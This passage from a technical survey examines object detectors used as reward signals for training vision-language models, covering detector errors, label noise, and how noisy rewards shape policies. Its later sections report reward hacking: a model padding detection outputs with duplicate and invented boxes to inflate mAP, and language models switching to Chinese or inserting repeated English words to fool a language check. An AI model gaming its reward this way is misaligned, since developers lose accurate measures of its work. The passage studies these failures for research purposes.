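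**Attributes** cause a different kind of error. When a phrase includes attributes, SAM 3 usually places the mask well if the phrase applies, but is less good at deciding whether it applies. Its location score for these phrases was 72.0, above its overall average of 66.1, but its recognition score was below average. Carion and colleagues also warn that SAM 3 supports only one or two attributes per phrase, so it wasn't designed for phrases like "small chipped blue ceramic mug".

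**Parts** have no domain of their own in SA-Co/Gold, and people don't always agree where they begin and end. For example, a mirror may or may not include its frame. **Materials** can be easy to detect if their names are familiar. Wu and colleagues found that SAM 3 accepted "glass" in 93% of photographs of transparent objects. SAM 3 does much worse when an object's material conflicts with its shape, as with a bird carved from crystal.

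**Drawings and paintings** are harder than photographs, but the effect depends on the detector. COCO-O shows COCO's categories as sketches, cartoons, paintings and other unusual images. Grounding DINO's average precision fell from 45.7 on COCO to 35.3 on COCO-O, while SAM 3's barely changed (56.4 and 55.7). One version of OWLv2, partly trained on LVIS, fell from 46.1 to 23.9, while another rose from 38.2 to 42.4. A result for one version of a detector may therefore not apply to another.

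SAM 3 loses most of its advantage on **documents and specialist images**. Roboflow100-VL collects 100 detection datasets from practical uses. Without further training, SAM 3 had an average precision of 15.2 on it, and Grounding DINO had 15.7. The next table shows SAM 3's results by type of image, before and after fine-tuning on a small set of labelled examples (the benchmark's "10-shot" setting).

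| Type of image | No fine-tuning | 10-shot fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| aerial | 24.0 | 35.4 |
| plants and animals | 23.9 | 39.6 |
| sports | 15.6 | 40.3 |
| documents | 12.9 | 35.8 |
| industrial | 9.0 | 40.4 |
| medical | 2.6 | 25.7 |

Carion and colleagues attribute the low scores to specialised category names that may mean little outside their own dataset. The large gains from a few examples support this, since SAM 3 could evidently learn to find many of the objects once shown what the names referred to. Whatever the cause, an off-the-shelf detector used as a reward gives little useful feedback to a policy reasoning about a chart or an X-ray.

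### Asking for an object that is not there

A policy that hallucinates gives the names of absent objects to the detector, and many detectors had little training in rejecting them. Grounding DINO treats detection as visual grounding, where the training data typically pairs an image with a caption that describes it and a box for each phrase. The model therefore learns to locate the named objects but not to judge whether they are present. Ordinary detection datasets include absent categories, but most are easy to reject, such as "giraffe" for a photograph of a kitchen.

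Average precision, the usual measure of a detector's success, depends on the order of the confidence scores, not their size, so halving every score would leave it unchanged. A reward program needs a detector that is reliable at a fixed threshold, and developers can raise average precision without achieving this. *Image Generators are Generalist Vision Learners* (2026) reports the best result so far on SA-Co's location score, but that score leaves out images in which the phrase is absent, so it does not show how well the model rejects absent objects.

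Carion and colleagues tested two remedies. The first was training on hard negatives, which are plausible phrases that do not apply to the image, such as "the purple and yellow post" for a street with posts of other colours.

| Hard negatives per image | Recognition score | Location score |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.44 | 62.4 |
| 5 | 0.62 | 62.9 |
| 15 | 0.67 | 62.4 |
| 30 | 0.68 | 62.8 |

Recognition improved greatly, mostly with the first five negatives, while localization hardly changed. Deciding whether an object is present seems to be a separate skill from locating it, and a model can lack the first even if it is good at the second.

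The second remedy was a presence score. SAM 3 calculates one probability that the phrase applies anywhere in the image and multiplies every box's score by it:

score of a box = P(the box matches, if the phrase applies) × P(the phrase applies)

SAM 3 multiplies a box's score by the presence score. If a box scores 0.9 for "monitor" but the presence score is 0.3, the result is 0.27, and SAM 3 discards the box at its usual threshold of 0.5. In a separate set of training runs, adding the presence score raised recognition from 0.77 to 0.82 but lowered location from 65.4 to 63.4. The hard negatives had a much larger effect.

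#### Misleading names

Liang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Pixels to Concepts*, tested detectors with names chosen to mislead them. They used an image generator to change one thing about an object in a photograph, and people then checked the results. Each of the 2,146 final images has a correct name and a misleading one:

- **Appearance:** a suitcase has a giraffe pattern, and the misleading name is "giraffe".
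- **Surroundings:** a teddy bear sits in snow, and the misleading name is "polar bear".
- **Material:** an aeroplane consists of cloud, and the misleading name is "real airplane".

The table shows how often each model accepted the misleading name. Grounded SAM 2 uses Grounding DINO to find boxes and SAM 2, an earlier segmenter, to turn them into masks.

| Model | Appearance | Surroundings | Material | All |
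|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grounded SAM 2 | 90.5% | 98.1% | 99.3% | 94.5% |
| YOLO-World | 18.7% | 70.5% | 89.6% | 47.6% |
| OWLv2 | 7.0% | 25.5% | 62.7% | 23.6% |
| SAM 3 | 10.3% | 7.9% | 66.3% | 21.2% |

These rates are not typical of everyday photographs, because Liang and colleagues designed the images to cause mistakes and kept only 4.4% of the edits. But ordinary photographs can cause similar errors. In an example from *No Labels, No Problem* (Marsili and Gkioxari, 2025), Grounding DINO mistakes baseball caps for helmets.

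The results for surroundings are the most relevant to hallucination, because VLMs often invent objects that suit the scene. Grounding DINO and YOLO-World, the two detectors in SENTINEL, accepted most of the names of such objects, while SAM 3 rejected more than 90% of them.

A location check like the one in Argos would miss most of these errors if the policy pointed at the same object. Grounded SAM 2 matched the misleading name to the edited object in 83% of all the tests.

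The results on materials depend partly on naming conventions, since some people would call a crystal dove a dove. Liang and colleagues avoid this ambiguity by using names such as "living dove" and "real airplane". A reward program that strips adjectives would query only "dove" or "airplane" and lose the distinction.

### Real objects that a presence score rejects

A presence score can also reject objects that are in the image, and the query's wording alone may cause this. Wu and colleagues found that SAM 3 accepted "glass" in 93% of images of transparent objects but "see-through object" in only 1% of them. For the camouflaged animals, it accepted the animal's own name in 67% of images and "camouflaged animal" in 6%. It accepted the plain noun more often in all 18 pairs they compared.

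In many of these cases, SAM 3 had located the object before the presence score removed it. With the query "camouflaged object", its final output on COD10K overlapped the animals with an average IoU of only 0.01. When Wu and colleagues set the presence score to 1 and changed nothing else, the IoU rose to 0.47. However, SAM 3 can't use this setting to decide whether an object exists, because the setting treats every queried object as present.

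Meta's *SAM 3.1*, which adds a new method for tracking several objects together in video, gave almost the same acceptance rates as SAM 3.

Adding words to a query can make SAM 3 miss an object, even when they don't change the query's meaning. *Training-Free Generalized Few-Shot Segmentation through Open-Vocabulary Semantic Arbitration* (2026) reports that SAM 3 returned no masks on any tested image when the query was "a photo of a" followed by a class name. It attributes this to SAM 3's training on bare names. SSAV uses a similar phrase in one of its four queries, so replacing OWL-ViT with SAM 3 there could worsen its results.

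The presence score is also unhelpful for counting, which takes the object's presence as given. On CountBench, a set of images with two to ten objects each, an internal version of SAM 3 counted correctly 94.0% of the time without the presence score and 89.3% with it. Both figures rely on a step that removes overlapping detections, because SAM 3 tends to return a group of objects as well as each member. With neither that step nor the presence score, accuracy was 84.8%. A program that checks a claim such as "two mugs" by counting boxes would need a similar step.

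### How the threshold trades one error for another

Marsili and Gkioxari lowered Grounding DINO's confidence threshold so that it would miss fewer objects, but it then reported too many. The best threshold varies even between versions of the same detector. Carion and colleagues tried thresholds in steps of 0.1 on LVIS and found that 0.4 was best for the smallest Grounding DINO and 0.2 for a larger version.

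The tests with misleading names show the effects these choices can have. The table shows precision and recall for deciding whether a name applies, calculated from the scores Liang and colleagues published because they do not list these values. Half of the names are correct, so a detector that accepted every name would have 50% precision and 100% recall.

| Model | Correct names accepted (recall) | Accepted names that are correct (precision) |
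|---|---|---|
| Grounded SAM 2 | almost 100% | 51% |
| YOLO-World | 89% | 65% |
| OWLv2 | 80% | 77% |
| SAM 3 | 80% | 79% |

Grounded SAM 2 misses very few objects here because it accepts almost every name it is given. A higher threshold would reject more of the misleading names, but also some correct ones. In the caption test by Sun and colleagues, Grounding DINO had a recall of 76% and a precision of 68%. The two tests differ in their images as well as their thresholds, so their results do not lie on a single precision-recall curve. They show that precision or recall on one kind of image is a poor guide to performance on another.

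SAM 3 has higher precision than YOLO-World but lower recall. On these images, SAM 3 would therefore suit a reward that adds credit when the detector finds a named object. If the reward instead subtracts credit when the detector doesn't find the object, YOLO-World would wrongly penalise fewer correct names.

### Errors in human labels

Human-drawn boxes avoid detector errors but have their own. COCO's annotators labelled only 80 categories, so there is no box to match when a policy correctly mentions a lamp or a curtain. The annotators also missed some objects within those categories.

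In *RePOPE*, Neuhaus and Hein (2025) measured these mistakes in POPE, a test made up of yes-or-no questions about objects, with answers taken from COCO's labels. Two people re-examined all 500 images and agreed on a new label for each question. POPE has three sets of 3,000 questions, which share 1,500 "yes" questions and differ in how the absent objects for the "no" questions were chosen.

| Original label | Confirmed | Wrong | Ambiguous |
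|---|---|---|---|
| yes | 76.9% | 9.3% | 13.8% |
| no, object chosen at random | 98.4% | 0.3% | 1.3% |
| no, object common in the dataset | 93.0% | 2.6% | 4.4% |
| no, object that often occurs with those shown | 90.5% | 2.2% | 7.3% |

About 140 of the 1,500 "yes" labels were wrong, usually because annotators had mistaken an object for a similar or related one. They labelled a scooter as a motorcycle, parsley as broccoli, and a mouse and keyboard as a laptop. The wrong "no" labels mostly involved objects that are hard to see, such as a person behind glass or a strip of carrot in coleslaw. Some cases were ambiguous, such as whether a teddy bear counts as a bear.

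Neuhaus and Hein ranked 17 VLMs by F1, which combines precision and recall, before and after these corrections. The correlation between the two rankings, averaged over the three sets of questions, is almost zero.

| Model | Rank on POPE | Rank on RePOPE | F1 on POPE | F1 on RePOPE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL2.5-26B | 1 | 10 | 90.1% | 91.3% |
| Ovis2-4B | 3 | 1 | 89.9% | 94.2% |
| InternVL2.5-8B | 4 | 12 | 89.7% | 91.1% |
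| InternVL2.5-78B | 12 | 2 | 88.7% | 94.1% |
| PaliGemma2-3B | 14 | 4 | 87.4% | 92.9% |

The models' original scores were close together, so small changes could reorder them. But the old labels also favoured models that often say "yes", because they counted "yes" as correct for some objects that were not there. InternVL2.5-78B says "yes" less often, and its recall rose from 83.1% on POPE to 93.4% on RePOPE because many of the objects it had apparently missed were absent or ambiguous.

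Label errors also affect estimates of how often good models hallucinate. In one experiment, *SpecLook* (2026) used the RePOPE labels to recheck 234 answers that POPE had marked wrong. Under the new labels, 137 were right, 56 were still wrong, and 41 were excluded as ambiguous. Hsu and colleagues also relied on COCO's labels, so the newer VLMs they studied may hallucinate less often than reported.

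More careful annotation reduces these errors, but people still disagree about what a phrase means, so some of a detector's apparent errors are differences of interpretation. Three annotators independently labelled part of SA-Co/Gold. Carion and colleagues compared the labels of two annotators chosen at random, treating one set as the detector's output and the other as the ground truth. The recognition score was 0.87 and the location score was 63.4. The annotators disagreed, for example, about whether a vehicle was a Jeep and how many pieces of broccoli to count.

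### Whether two detectors make the same mistakes

SENTINEL's rule that two detectors must agree works best if their errors are independent, which is unlikely because detectors often share training data. Grounding DINO and YOLO-World were both trained on Objects365, a large set of photographs with boxes around objects from 365 categories, and on many of the same captioned images. SAM 3's training data also includes Objects365. An object that is rare or badly labelled in that dataset could cause errors in all three.

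One detector can also help produce the training data for another. For SAM 3's first round of data, an existing open-vocabulary detector proposed the boxes, and SAM 2 turned them into masks. People then checked the masks and looked for missing objects, which probably removed many of the detector's errors but may have left some.

Detectors may also share errors because their text encoders are similar. Grounding DINO uses BERT, a language model trained on text alone, whereas YOLO-World and the OWL detectors use text encoders from CLIP-type models. If an encoder gives "handbag" and "shopping bag" nearly the same vector, every detector that relies on it may confuse the two. SENTINEL's two detectors use different encoders, which gives some protection against shared errors of this kind. Sun and colleagues combined YOLO-World and TagCLIP, whose encoders are more closely related.

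Liang and colleagues report totals for each detector but not which errors they share, though the totals set a minimum for the overlap. In the material tests, Grounded SAM 2 accepted 99.3% of the misleading names and YOLO-World accepted 89.6%, so at least 88.9% of the names must have fooled both. In the tests with changed surroundings, at least 68.6% fooled both. If Grounding DINO and YOLO-World gave these same answers in SENTINEL, its agreement rule would label every name that fooled both as factual.

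Those overlaps are large mainly because both detectors accept so many names. SAM 3 and OWLv2 are a better test of independence because each accepted less than a quarter of the misleading names overall. If their errors were independent across the whole benchmark, both would have accepted the wrong name in about 107 of the 2,146 images, but the totals for the material tests alone imply that both did so in at least 128. If their errors were independent within each type of edit, the expected number would be about 204. Their errors are therefore related, at least in that both fail most often on the same kind of image.

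The two models also miss some of the same correct names. In the material tests, the published scores imply that SAM 3 accepted the correct name only about 42% of the time and OWLv2 about 31%. Their misses must therefore overlap on at least a quarter of the correct names, which an agreement rule would label hallucinated.

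## What detector errors teach the model during training

When a detector misses a real object or reports one that is not there, the policy receives the wrong reward. The training algorithm cannot distinguish wrong rewards from correct ones, so it makes the policy more likely to write whatever scored higher. Even if the policy never exploits a loophole, its descriptions can get worse. Most predictably, the policy stops mentioning real objects that the detector often misses.

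### When leaving an object out pays

Suppose a reward adds *a* for each named object that the detector finds and subtracts *c* for each one it does not find. If the detector finds a certain real object with probability *r*, naming the object earns on average

r · a − (1 − r) · c

Leaving it out earns 0, so naming it pays only if

r > c / (a + c)

If the penalty equals the credit (c = a), the detector must find the object more than half the time. If the penalty is three times the credit (c = 3a), the detector must find it more than 75% of the time.

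When the detector misses an object, rollouts that name it score lower on average than rollouts that leave it out, and the update makes naming it less likely. Over many images, the policy can learn which kinds of object tend to lower the score, such as small or half-hidden ones.

The table applies the rule to detection rates from earlier sections, with a = 1. The rates come from different tests, so they can't be used to rank the detectors.

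| Real objects | Detector | Found | Average reward, c = 1 | Average reward, c = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| transparent objects, queried as "glass" | SAM 3 | 93% | +0.86 | +0.72 |
| objects in captions | Grounding DINO | 76% | +0.52 | +0.04 |
| camouflaged animals, queried by name | SAM 3 | 67% | +0.34 | −0.32 |
| objects in captions | YOLO-World | 66% | +0.32 | −0.36 |
| objects made of an unusual material | SAM 3 | 42% | −0.16 | −1.32 |

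With a perfect detector, a high penalty for wrong answers would be useful. If the penalty were three times the reward (c = 3a), the policy would learn to name an object only when it had more than a 75% chance of being right. A detector that misses objects also penalizes correct answers, which discourages the policy from naming even objects it recognizes well.

The same rule applies to absent objects, with *r* as the probability of a false positive. In images designed to mislead detectors, YOLO-World accepted 70.5% of the false names that suited an object's surroundings. Using such a name raises the expected reward at c = a but lowers it at c = 3a. Tripling the penalty would therefore discourage these false claims, but it would also discourage the policy from naming the real objects in captions, because YOLO-World finds them only 66% of the time.

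A reward can have this effect without an explicit penalty. In Argos, the reward program by Tan and colleagues, the spatial score is the mean over all points in a response. Adding a point raises the expected mean only if its chance of scoring exceeds the mean of the others. If the others average 0.9, a new point must score more than 90% of the time, which is as strict as making the penalty for a miss nine times the credit for a hit. The threshold rises as the policy gets better at placing points.

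### How GRPO magnifies a single miss

For example, four rollouts might all give the right answer and point correctly at real objects, while the detector misses one object in one of them. With equal weights in the gated reward and a reasoning score of 1 for all four, that rollout scores (1 + 0 + 1) / 3 = 0.67 if the missed object was its only one. The other three score 1.

| What the detector misses | Reward of the affected rollout | Its advantage | Advantage of the other three | Its advantage without dividing by the standard deviation |
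|---|---|---|---|---|
| the rollout's only object | 0.67 | −1.73 | +0.58 | −0.25 |
| one of its five objects | 0.93 | −1.73 | +0.58 | −0.05 |
| nothing, or the reward checks only the answer | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

An answer-only reward would give every rollout in this group an advantage of zero, so the whole update comes from the detector's mistake. The rollout it wrongly penalizes gets an advantage of −1.73, compared with −1 for a wrong answer in a group with two right and two wrong answers.

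The size of the mistake makes no difference, because GRPO divides by the group's standard deviation, which shrinks along with the differences in reward. *Many Right Answers, One Training Example* (2026), a paper on recommender systems, derives the general result. If one reward in a group of eight is higher than the other seven, which are equal, its advantage is 2.47 however small the gap, using a slightly different formula for the standard deviation. *RAGEN-2* (2026) proves the related result that noise in the update grows as the variance of the rewards shrinks.

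One remedy is to subtract the group mean without dividing by the standard deviation. *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025) tested this on open-ended writing, where a learned model gives closely spaced, noisy scores. The win rate on AlpacaEval, a test of general instruction following, rose from 57.0% to 61.2%. In mathematics, with exact rewards of 0 or 1, the change had little effect. *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026) also reports faster improvement without the division. Neither experiment used a detector, but detector scores averaged over several objects are also closely spaced and noisy.

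Dividing by the group's standard deviation also magnifies correct signals. If one rollout in a group of four describes an object that isn't in the image and the detector correctly flags it, a developer would want that rollout to get an advantage of −1.73. Whether to keep the division therefore depends on how many of the small reward differences come from real differences between rollouts rather than detector errors. As the policy improves, more groups contain only right answers, so detector results alone determine a growing share of the updates.

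### Which errors cancel within a group

A detector normally gives the same result for the same image and object name. If every rollout says "mug" and the detector misses the mug, all the rewards fall equally and the advantages don't change. Errors affect the advantages when the rollouts name different objects or use different words for the same one.

The next table shows four invented groups. As before, all the answers are right and the gated reward uses equal weights. The image in each group contains a keyboard and a mug.

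| Objects named in the four rollouts | Detector | Rewards | Advantages |
|---|---|---|---|
| all say "mug" | misses it | 0.67 for all | 0 for all |
| two say "cup", two say "mug" | finds "cup", misses "mug" | 1, 1, 0.67, 0.67 | +1, +1, −1, −1 |
| two name the keyboard, two name the keyboard and the mug | finds the keyboard, misses the mug | 1, 1, 0.83, 0.83 | +1, +1, −1, −1 |
| three name the keyboard, one also invents a monitor | finds both | 1 for all | 0 for all |

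In the "cup" and "mug" group, the policy learns to use the word the detector recognises, which may do little harm. When only some rollouts mention the mug, the policy learns to leave it out. The detector errors that still affect training after rollouts are compared within a group are thus the ones that favour omission. The false positive for the monitor causes no update here, so the policy is not corrected for inventing it.

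Experiments on text suggest that errors are more damaging when they affect only some rollouts. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) reviews 58 studies of faulty verifiers, the programs or models that score responses in reinforcement learning. It reports that Plesner and colleagues reversed some rewards for programming tasks. Reversing 10% of individual rewards lowered performance by 3.0 to 4.7 points, compared with less than 2 points for reversing every reward in up to 15% of groups. This is likely because reversing one reward in a group of correct responses creates a false difference between them, whereas reversing every reward leaves them all equal.

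Sampling more rollouts may not average out detector errors. *Are Verifier Errors Independent Within a GRPO Group?* (Xin, 2026) reports a correlation of 0.53 between a verifier's errors on eight solutions to the same mathematics problem. At that correlation, eight solutions provide about as much information as 1.7 independent ones. Xin notes that shared difficulty could explain part of the correlation. Errors in detector-based rewards may be even more strongly correlated, because all the rollouts in a group describe the same image.

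### Random and systematic errors

A detector error is random if it is equally likely for every true claim, or for every false one. It is systematic if its likelihood depends on something in the image or the response, such as an object's size or the word the policy uses. More training data averages out random errors but reinforces the effect of systematic ones.

Suppose three quarters of the real objects in a dataset are large and one quarter are small. Two detectors each find 80% of the objects overall, and the reward is +1 for a found object and −1 for a missed one.

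| Detector | Large objects found | Small objects found | Average reward for a large object | Average reward for a small object |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| random errors | 80% | 80% | +0.6 | +0.6 |
| systematic errors | 95% | 35% | +0.9 | −0.3 |

With random errors, naming a real object earns a positive reward on average, whatever its size, and more examples make this clearer. With systematic errors, ten mentions of small objects could easily earn a positive total by chance, but the average over a thousand mentions will almost certainly be close to −0.3. More data therefore trains the policy to leave out small objects more consistently.

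For random errors, Youden's index, J, predicts the direction of learning. J is the probability that the verifier accepts a true claim minus the probability that it accepts a false one. *Rate or Fate?* (2026) shows that GRPO moves towards correct responses if J is above 0, drifts if J is 0, and moves towards incorrect responses if J is below 0. In practice, models can often learn from very noisy rewards. Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment by Lv and colleagues, who reversed the rewards for 40% of questions. Qwen2.5-7B reached 72.0% on a mathematics test, compared with 75.9% without noise. However, Llama-3.1-8B collapsed with only 30% reversed.

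By this measure, many detectors are good enough on average, but J can still be negative for some categories. The three-tool formula of Sun and colleagues has a J of about 0.49, since it accepts 71% of objects labelled present and 22% of those labelled absent. In Liang and colleagues' tests with misleading names, SAM 3 accepted about 80% of the correct names and 21% of the misleading ones, a J of 0.59. For objects made of an unusual material, it accepted about 42% of the correct names and 66% of the misleading ones, a J of −0.24. A reward based on SAM 3 would push the policy towards the false name on those images, and training on more of them would push it further. The images were chosen to be difficult, so a negative J is probably rare in everyday photographs.

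In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) tested systematic errors by training small language models to add and subtract decimals, a task where they could calculate the true reward alongside the faulty one. One verifier rejected every answer written in English, even if it was correct. This slowed training but did not stop it, because the models found ways around the rule. Qwen3-1.7B learned to answer in Chinese, and OLMo3-7B inserted repeated English words that confused the language-detection software.

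When a detector misses an object, a policy that describes images can sometimes get around the error by changing a word, such as writing "cup" instead of "mug". If no wording works, it can leave the object out. A model solving a math problem can't leave out the answer, because it then gets no reward. Results from mathematics may therefore underestimate how much false negatives harm image descriptions.

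Egashira and colleagues also found that the overall error rate poorly predicts how much a verifier's errors harm training. They compared a verifier that accepted wrong answers slightly above or below the true value with one that accepted them on only one side. The one-sided verifier made fewer errors at the start of training but led to worse results, apparently because it consistently pushed answers in one direction.

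### Whether false positives do more harm

In the reward with credit *a* and penalty *c*, a false negative lowers the reward by *a* + *c*, from +*a* to −*c*, and a false positive raises it by the same amount. Any difference in harm must come from how often each error occurs and how the policy responds.

An older experiment on games supports the claim that false positives are worse. In *The Dark Side of Rich Rewards*, Huang, Liu and colleagues (2024) trained agents to follow written instructions in Crafter, Montezuma's Revenge and Minigrid. CLIP and a related video model provided the rewards by measuring how well an agent's behaviour matched the instruction. Two methods of this kind scored 41% and 49% below an agent that received extra rewards only for exploring.

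To compare the two kinds of error, Huang and colleagues replaced the matching model with an artificial reward. One version left out some of the rewards for reaching subgoals in the instructions. The other rewarded every subgoal and added a one-off reward of 0.1 at a certain percentage of map locations. The false rewards lowered the final score more than the missing ones did.

Huang and colleagues explain the difference theoretically. In their analysis, a reward that overestimates progress weakens the guarantee on the agent's performance, but one that underestimates progress does not. They also observed that the matching model's false rewards encouraged unwanted behaviour. In Montezuma's Revenge, for example, agents received rewards for falling off cliffs.

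The comparison has a weakness, because the same percentage does not mean the same number of errors. On a map with 1,000 locations and 5 subgoals, a 20% setting removes one real reward but adds 200 false ones. Huang and colleagues also acknowledge that rewards in these games are very rare, which may exaggerate the harm from false positives.

More recent evidence from text is consistent with this. In arithmetic experiments by Egashira and colleagues, systematic false negatives mostly delayed learning, but false positives could halt progress early or make accuracy collapse. The difference is smaller for random errors. Gupta and Joshi cite results from *Rate or Fate?* on programming tasks, where the final score was 20.8 without errors. With J at 0.3, it was 16.0 when most errors were false negatives and 14.6 when most were false positives.

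#### When a wrong reward helps

Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, argue that the harm also depends on which response receives the wrong reward. They analyse a simplified policy that chooses between a fixed set of responses to one prompt. In the simplest case, the policy's preference for a response *y* grows at the rate

π(y) · (r(y) − V)

where π(y) is the current probability of the response, r(y) is its reward and V is the policy's average reward. A common, mediocre response can therefore grow faster than a rare, excellent one.

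Suppose the best response has a reward of 1 and a probability of 1%, a mediocre one has a reward of 0.8 and a probability of 20%, and all others have a reward of −1. The average reward is −0.62. The best response grows at a rate of 0.01 × 1.62 = 0.016 and the mediocre one at 0.20 × 1.42 = 0.284, about 17 times as fast. The policy can get stuck on the mediocre response for a long time. Shang and colleagues prove that this delay can grow without limit as the best response becomes rarer. Wrongly giving the mediocre response a low reward avoids the delay, so a false negative can speed up learning.

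In their analysis, a wrong reward has little effect if the response is very unlikely. A wrong reward that is still below the policy's initial average also has little effect, unless it goes to the best response.

The best image description is usually complete, and each extra object it mentions gives the detector another chance to miss something. False negatives therefore tend to affect the best responses, where they do harm, rather than the short, safe ones, where they might help.

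Even with a perfect detector, a policy that earns credit for each object it finds might learn to name only the easy ones. Shang and colleagues found a similar problem when they trained Qwen3-1.7B to follow two instructions at once. When one instruction was much easier and each earned half the reward, the model sometimes learned only the easier one. Rewarding only responses that followed both could fix this, but in other cases partial credit worked and the stricter reward failed.

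#### What carries over to describing images

The closest evidence on image descriptions comes from SENTINEL, where treating uncertain objects as factual led to slightly more hallucination than treating them as hallucinated. This suggests that false positives do more harm than false negatives, but the gap is only about six responses out of 300. The test also measured only hallucination, not whether false negatives made the policy leave out more real objects.

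False negatives are also likely to be much more common than false positives. In the earlier example of 1,000 named objects, the detector wrongly rejected 180 real ones and wrongly accepted 10 invented ones. Even if each false positive did several times as much harm as a false negative, the false negatives could do more harm in total.

The finding therefore applies only partly here. False positives are probably the worse error for a developer who mainly wants to prevent invented objects, because they directly reward the model for inventing them. False negatives may matter more for a developer who also wants complete descriptions. A direct test would vary the two error rates separately while training a VLM to describe images, but none of these experiments did that.

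### Measured trade-offs between precision and recall

Mañas, D'Oro and colleagues, in *Controlling Multimodal LLMs via Reward-guided Decoding* (2025), measured how much object recall a VLM loses when a reward favours precision. Their method does not train the VLM. It samples up to 30 candidates for each sentence, keeps the one with the highest score, and continues from there. The score is

w · R_hal + (1 − w) · R_rec

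where w is a weight between 0 and 1. The hallucination reward, R_hal, comes from PaliGemma, a small VLM that they trained on pairs of better and worse responses. It uses no detector. It preferred the right response in 82% of held-out pairs, but in only 68% of pairs from another dataset.

The recall reward, R_rec, uses the detector OWLv2 to list the objects in the image. A language tool extracts the nouns from the caption, and a text model matches the two lists by meaning. The reward is the number of caption nouns with a match, divided by the number of objects on OWLv2's list.

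The table shows results for LLaVA-1.5-7B on COCO images.

| Weight w | Object mentions that are hallucinated | Captions with a hallucinated object | Object recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| ordinary output, no reward | 15.1% | 48.9% | 81.3% |
| 1 (hallucination reward only) | 4.5% | 18.2% | 76.0% |
| 0.5 | 5.3% | 22.5% | 78.6% |
| 0.25 | 7.7% | 32.6% | 81.6% |
| 0 (recall reward only) | 24.2% | 73.4% | 85.2% |

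Using only the hallucination reward removes most hallucinations but lowers recall by about five points. The resulting captions are slightly longer than the ordinary ones, so length alone would not reveal the omissions. Using only the recall reward has the opposite effect. This reward has no penalty for invented objects, which corresponds to c = 0 in the omission rule, so naming any object with some chance of a match raises the expected reward.

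Although there is a trade-off between the two rewards, precision can improve without lowering recall. At a weight of 0.25, the VLM hallucinates about half as often as in its ordinary output and names just as many of the real objects. On AMBER, the hallucination reward alone reduced hallucinations and raised recall from 49.3% to 52.4%.

Against COCO's labels, OWLv2 had a precision of only 63% and a recall of only 56%, yet the reward based on it still raised the caption's recall. But such a reward can't correct a caption for leaving out objects that the detector missed. If OWLv2 misses a mug, the mug is not on the list, so leaving it out of the caption doesn't lower the reward. The recall figures in the table would not show this problem for most kinds of object, because COCO's labels cover only 80 common categories.

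Each object also counts for less in the recall reward when the detector lists more of them. OWLv2 found an average of 21.4 objects in a sample of COCO images and 9.9 in a sample from AMBER, so one more matching noun adds about 0.05 to the reward on COCO and 0.10 on AMBER. Mañas and colleagues found that the best weight differed between the two tests for this reason. A balance tuned on one set of images may therefore encourage too much or too little caution on another.

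Llama 3.2 Vision, a newer model, shows a smaller trade-off. The hallucination reward alone lowered its share of hallucinated mentions from 5.8% to 4.4% and its recall from 71.5% to 69.5%. Its ordinary recall was already about ten points below LLaVA-1.5's. Mañas and colleagues suggest that earlier training on preferences and safety may have made it more cautious. This explanation would fit the omission rule. However, the two models also differ in design and training data, and their prompts asked for descriptions of different lengths.

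## How models raise the reward without seeing better

A policy can raise its reward by writing responses that the reward program scores too highly, without describing images more accurately. This is reward hacking, and it does not require the policy to understand the reward program. If a rollout gets too high a score by chance, training makes similar rollouts more likely.

Three studies of VLMs found that models raised their reward without seeing better when the reward came from a metric, a keyword list or a language model judge. None of the studies used a detector in its reward, so they are only indirect evidence about detector-based rewards.

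### A metric that ignores absent objects

In *VLM-R1*, Shen, Liu and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-VL-3B with GRPO to detect objects. The prompt lists several objects, including one to three taken from other images, and the policy returns a labelled box for each object it finds. The reward compares these boxes with human-drawn ones.

At first the reward was mean average precision (mAP). For each category, the scoring program goes through the policy's boxes from most to least confident. After each box, it calculates precision (the share of boxes so far that match a human-drawn box) and recall (the share of human-drawn boxes matched so far). Average precision is the mean precision across all levels of recall, and mAP is the mean of average precision over the categories.

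Recall can't be calculated for a category with no human-drawn box, so the standard COCO program leaves that category out of mAP. This matters little for a whole dataset, because almost every category appears in some image. A training reward, however, scores one response to one image. Suppose the prompt asks for a dog, a bench, a kite and an umbrella, and the image shows only the dog and the bench. The model's boxes for the kite and the umbrella then have no effect on mAP, so the penalty *c* in the omission rule is zero.

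Duplicate boxes can also leave the score unchanged. For each level of recall, the program uses the highest precision at that level or any higher one, so a box that comes after the last correct match has no effect. In training, the policy's responses grew much longer and filled with redundant boxes, both right and wrong.

Shen and colleagues fixed this with a penalty they call odLength:

reward = mAP × min(1, number of human-drawn boxes / number of the policy's boxes)

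The table applies it to the image of the dog and the bench.

| Policy's boxes | mAP | odLength factor | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| dog, bench | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| dog, bench, invented kite, invented umbrella | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| dog, bench, six more copies of the dog box | 1 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| dog | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| dog, invented kite | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |

The last two rows show a gap in the penalty, which applies only when the policy's boxes outnumber the human-drawn ones. A policy that has missed an object can therefore still invent one without penalty. The penalty is also weak in crowded images. If the policy has found ten real objects, an invented eleventh lowers the reward only from 1 to 0.91.

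The effect was still large. Shen and colleagues tested the models on a subset of COCO, with all 80 categories in the prompt, and on OVDEval, a harder detection test with misleading categories.

| Training reward | mAP on COCO | Precision | Recall | Score on OVDEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none (before training) | 14.2 | 56.1% | 33.8% | 25.5 |
| average precision at an IoU of 0.5 | 11.4 | 45.3% | 31.9% | 21.5 |
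| mAP | 11.8 | 46.0% | 33.3% | 21.7 |
| mAP with odLength | 21.1 | 67.3% | 43.8% | 31.0 |

Training with mAP as the reward lowered the model's mAP on the test, which uses the same formula but applies it to the whole dataset, where invented boxes do count. Listing more categories did not raise recall either. With odLength, the model improved on all four measures, though the gain in precision is uncertain. The paper's tables give the final model's precision as 67.3%, but its text gives 57.6%, which would be barely higher than the untrained model's.

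### A keyword check for visual evidence

One might expect a reward to be harder to exploit if it also checks what the policy says about the image. Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning*, tested this on requests that come with an image. The policy should answer harmless requests and refuse risky ones. They trained Qwen3-VL models of four sizes with three rewards:

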